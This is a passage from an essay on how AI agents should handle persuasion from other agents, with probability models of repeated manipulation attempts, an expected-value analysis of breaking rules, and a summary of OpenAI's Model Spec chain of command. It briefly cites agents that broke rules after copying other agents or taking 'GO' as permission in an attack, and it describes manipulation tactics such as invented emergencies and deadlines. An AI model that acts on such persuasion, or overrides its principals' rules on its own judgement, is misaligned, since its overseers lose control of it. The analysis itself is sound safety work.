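A more practical problem is deciding who counts as a peer. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* says that steadfast views, which let you keep your own opinion in a disagreement, prevent other people from vetoing how things seem to you. If others treated a hostile agent as a peer by default, it would gain something like a veto, because it could push their confidence towards 50 percent just by contradicting them. An agent therefore needs some evidence that another agent is reliable and honest before giving its opinion equal weight. It also mustn't treat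 the disagreement itself as proof of unreliability, because that would bring back the dogmatism.

### Copies of the same model

OpenAI now offers a mode in which a model starts several subagents, gives each one part of a task, and combines their work. Subagents that are copies of one model aren't independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes, even though they look like ideal peers because they have the same parameters and average accuracy.

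Suppose two copies are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. They always agree on half the questions, and their errors are independent on the other half.

| | Two independent agents | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that their answer is right when they agree | 94% | 86% |
| Chance that a given one is right when they disagree | 50% | 50% |

Shared mistakes make agreement between copies less informative, so an agent should discount a copy's agreement, especially after a long discussion like those Batra and colleagues studied. Shared mistakes don't change how the agent should respond to disagreement. When two copies with the same information disagree, neither has the better claim to be right, so the equal weight view suits them unusually well.

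The 50 percent figure applies only if both copies have read the same things. A copy may be more likely to be right if it has found a new document, or less likely if it has spent an hour reading a manipulator's messages. An agent whose copy disagrees with it should therefore first ask what the copy has read.

### Believing an argument without acting on it

An agent can take an argument seriously and change its beliefs without changing what it does. Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to open a folder, and a teammate argues convincingly that the restriction is left over from an audit that ended last month. The agent might raise the probability that the restriction is obsolete from 10 to 60 percent. It can report this to its principals, the people whose instructions it works under, and ask whether the rule still stands. It leaves the folder closed until they answer.

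People often hold firm against arguments they cannot refute. Alexander says that nobody they know has a coherent answer to the argument that we live in a computer simulation, and that none of them live as if they accepted it. The essay's most dramatic example is an engineer who hears a good argument for terrorism. Someone who thinks "You can prove anything with arguments" does not act on such an argument, even if they cannot rebut it.

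The separation fails when a rule depends on a fact. If the agent may open the folder once somebody lifts the restriction, a persuader only has to convince it that somebody has. The agent should confirm such a fact with someone who has the authority to lift the restriction, through a channel the persuader doesn't control. For most other facts, being persuaded too easily is a smaller risk, because the agent can correct its belief later.

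### Two hundred attempts

An agent that judges every argument on its merits also has to get it right every time. Suppose a persuader has a 1 percent chance of talking it into breaking a rule on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The persuader's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50 percent after 69 attempts. To keep the total risk over 200 attempts below 5 percent, the agent would have to fall for fewer than one attempt in about 3,900. The same figures apply to a persuader who tries one argument on each of 200 agents, if the agents' mistakes are independent.

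Real attempts are rarely independent. If all 200 are rewordings of one argument, an agent that resists the first will probably resist the others, and the total risk may be little more than 1 percent. A persuader who learns from each failed attempt could have a better than 87 percent chance of eventually succeeding. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but a failure rate that looks excellent in a single test can still be too high for an agent that strangers can approach as often as they like.

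A fixed rule reduces the risk only if the agent follows it. An agent that rejects arguments for breaking a rule may still copy other agents that break it, as the Check Point agent did.

Reporting the attempts helps even when the agent refuses every time. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of leading somebody to stop the persuader. The chance that the persuader succeeds before being stopped is then

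0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

The risk falls from 87 to 17 percent, although the agent is no better at judging arguments.

### When breaking a rule is worth the risk

A rule that is never broken has a cost too, because some arguments for breaking it are sound. Let s be the share of convincing arguments for breaking the rule that are sound. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule when the argument is sound, and L the loss when it isn't. An agent that gives in to every convincing argument gains sG − (1 − s)L on average, compared with zero if it holds firm. Holding firm is therefore better when

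(1 − s)L > sG.

The following cases are made up, with G and L in the same arbitrary units.

| What breaking the rule involves | s | G | L | sG | (1 − s)L | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a formatting rule | 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Give in |
| Opening a restricted file | 50% | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | Hold firm |
| Opening the same file, with very reliable teammates | 95% | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Give in |
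| Deleting the only copy of a database | 95% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 50 | Hold firm |
| Contacting an outsider who may be in danger | 10% | 200 | 10 | 20 | 9 | Give in |

The two policies have the same expected value when s = L / (L + G). If the possible loss is ten times the possible gain, the agent should give in only if more than 91 percent of the arguments that convince it are sound. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the figure is 99.9 percent. Few agents could show that they judge arguments that reliably, so holding firm is usually right when a mistake would be severe and irreversible.

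In the last row, giving in is the better choice even though nine in ten of the arguments are unsound, because the gain is so large. A manipulator can exploit this by inventing a bigger emergency. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit in return for your wallet. If the agent accepts whatever gain the speaker states, no ordinary loss can outweigh that gain. But the more manipulators can gain by inventing emergencies, the smaller the share of reported emergencies that will be real. If only one such argument in a thousand is sound, sG falls from 20 to 0.2 and the agent should hold firm.

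The agent's own policy also affects s. Suppose an agent receives ten sound arguments and ten unsound ones each month, all convincing, so that s, the share that are sound, is 50 percent. If manipulators learn that the agent gives in and send 190 unsound arguments instead of ten, s drops to 5 percent. With equal stakes, giving in and holding firm are equally good choices at 50 percent, but holding firm is clearly better at 5 percent. Manipulators have less reason to write to an agent known for never giving in.

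The inequality also leaves out the option of asking the agent's principals. If they always answer correctly and in time, asking gains sG − d on average, where d is the burden of asking, including any delay. Asking is better than holding firm if d is less than sG, and better than giving in if d is less than (1 − s)L. In the last row of the table, asking is the best choice unless d is more than 9. An agent should therefore break a high-stakes rule without asking only in a real emergency. This gives manipulators a reason to invent deadlines, like the six-minute one on the Hugging Face message board.

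### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision updated the chain of command, which determines which instructions a model follows when they conflict. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a new section on human oversight. OpenAI wants its models to remain correctable, to reveal errors and risks, and not to get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

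Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's fixed rules have the highest authority, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. The outputs of tools and models, including the model's own earlier messages, have no authority. A model should treat instructions in quoted text or tool outputs as information, unless someone with authority has delegated some of it to that source. For example, a coding assistant could follow a project's README because the user would normally want that.

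Under these rules, another agent's message can give a model reason to believe something, but the message alone doesn't authorize the model to act. OpenAI also told models not to let commands, moral appeals or logical arguments in lower-ranking messages affect how they interpret higher-ranking rules, and to "generally refuse to engage in arguments" about how those rules applied. This is close to epistemic learned helplessness, but limited to arguments about the model's own rules.

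OpenAI also told models what to do instead of breaking a rule. If a task required going beyond what the user had agreed to, the model had to tell the user and ask for approval, even if going ahead seemed to be in the user's interest. Any agents it delegated work to had to stay within the same limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, and those procedures include turning off two-factor authentication. The model points out that somebody may have tampered with the page and asks the user to confirm the instructions before acting.

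OpenAI gives models more room to argue about facts and advice. The 2025 version compared a good model to a conscientious employee who pushes back politely instead of saying yes to everything "like a sycophant", and who respects the user's final decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A message without authority still counts as information, so a model can accept a factual correction from another agent without treating that agent as its boss.

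These describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow them. The agent that took "GO" as permission during the Hugging Face attack did what the 2025 rules were meant to prevent.

### Sound moral arguments against a rule

The most serious objection to fixed rules is that they also block sound moral correction. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had been researching the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States. Almost everyone involved, including Supreme Court justices, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.

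Holding firm protects whatever rule is already in place. Butler held firm against a convincing argument for something terrible, but once the law was in force, holding firm to the rules meant carrying out sterilisations, however good the arguments against them. A developer could make a comparable moral mistake in a model's rules, and every copy of the model would then keep to those rules.

One reply is that an agent can pass a moral argument to the people who can change the rule. They can take their time, consult others and then correct every copy at once. This works only if somebody reads the reports and takes them seriously. If the principals respond properly to a share q of the reports, asking gains only qsG − d on average. With q at 10 percent, the benefit of asking in the case of the outsider in danger falls from 20 to 2, before subtracting d. If the principals are doing something wrong,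 reporting to them may achieve nothing.

Another reply is that an agent can refuse to take part in something without taking forbidden action to stop it. An official who objected to sterilisation could have declined to perform it. OpenAI's 2025 rules included a limited version of this idea, under which a model was to default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflicted. Models were also not to act as enforcers of morality, for example by whistleblowing on their own initiative. A misled agent will usually do less damage by refusing than by acting. But refusal doesn't help when inaction causes the harm, as when someone in danger needs a warning. Manipulators could also use moral arguments to talk agents out of useful work.

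Defenders of fixed rules can also point out that nobody yet knows how often a model is right when a moral argument convinces it. Researchers can measure how well models handle corrections to trivia answers because they have an answer key, but there is no agreed key for moral questions. The objector can rightly reply that developers' moral judgement is unproven too. But people outside the company can read and criticise a published rule, while an exception that an agent makes on its own may go unnoticed until it has caused harm. If agents build a record of moral objections that people later accept, developers will have a reason to relax particular rules, starting with those where a mistake is easy to undo.
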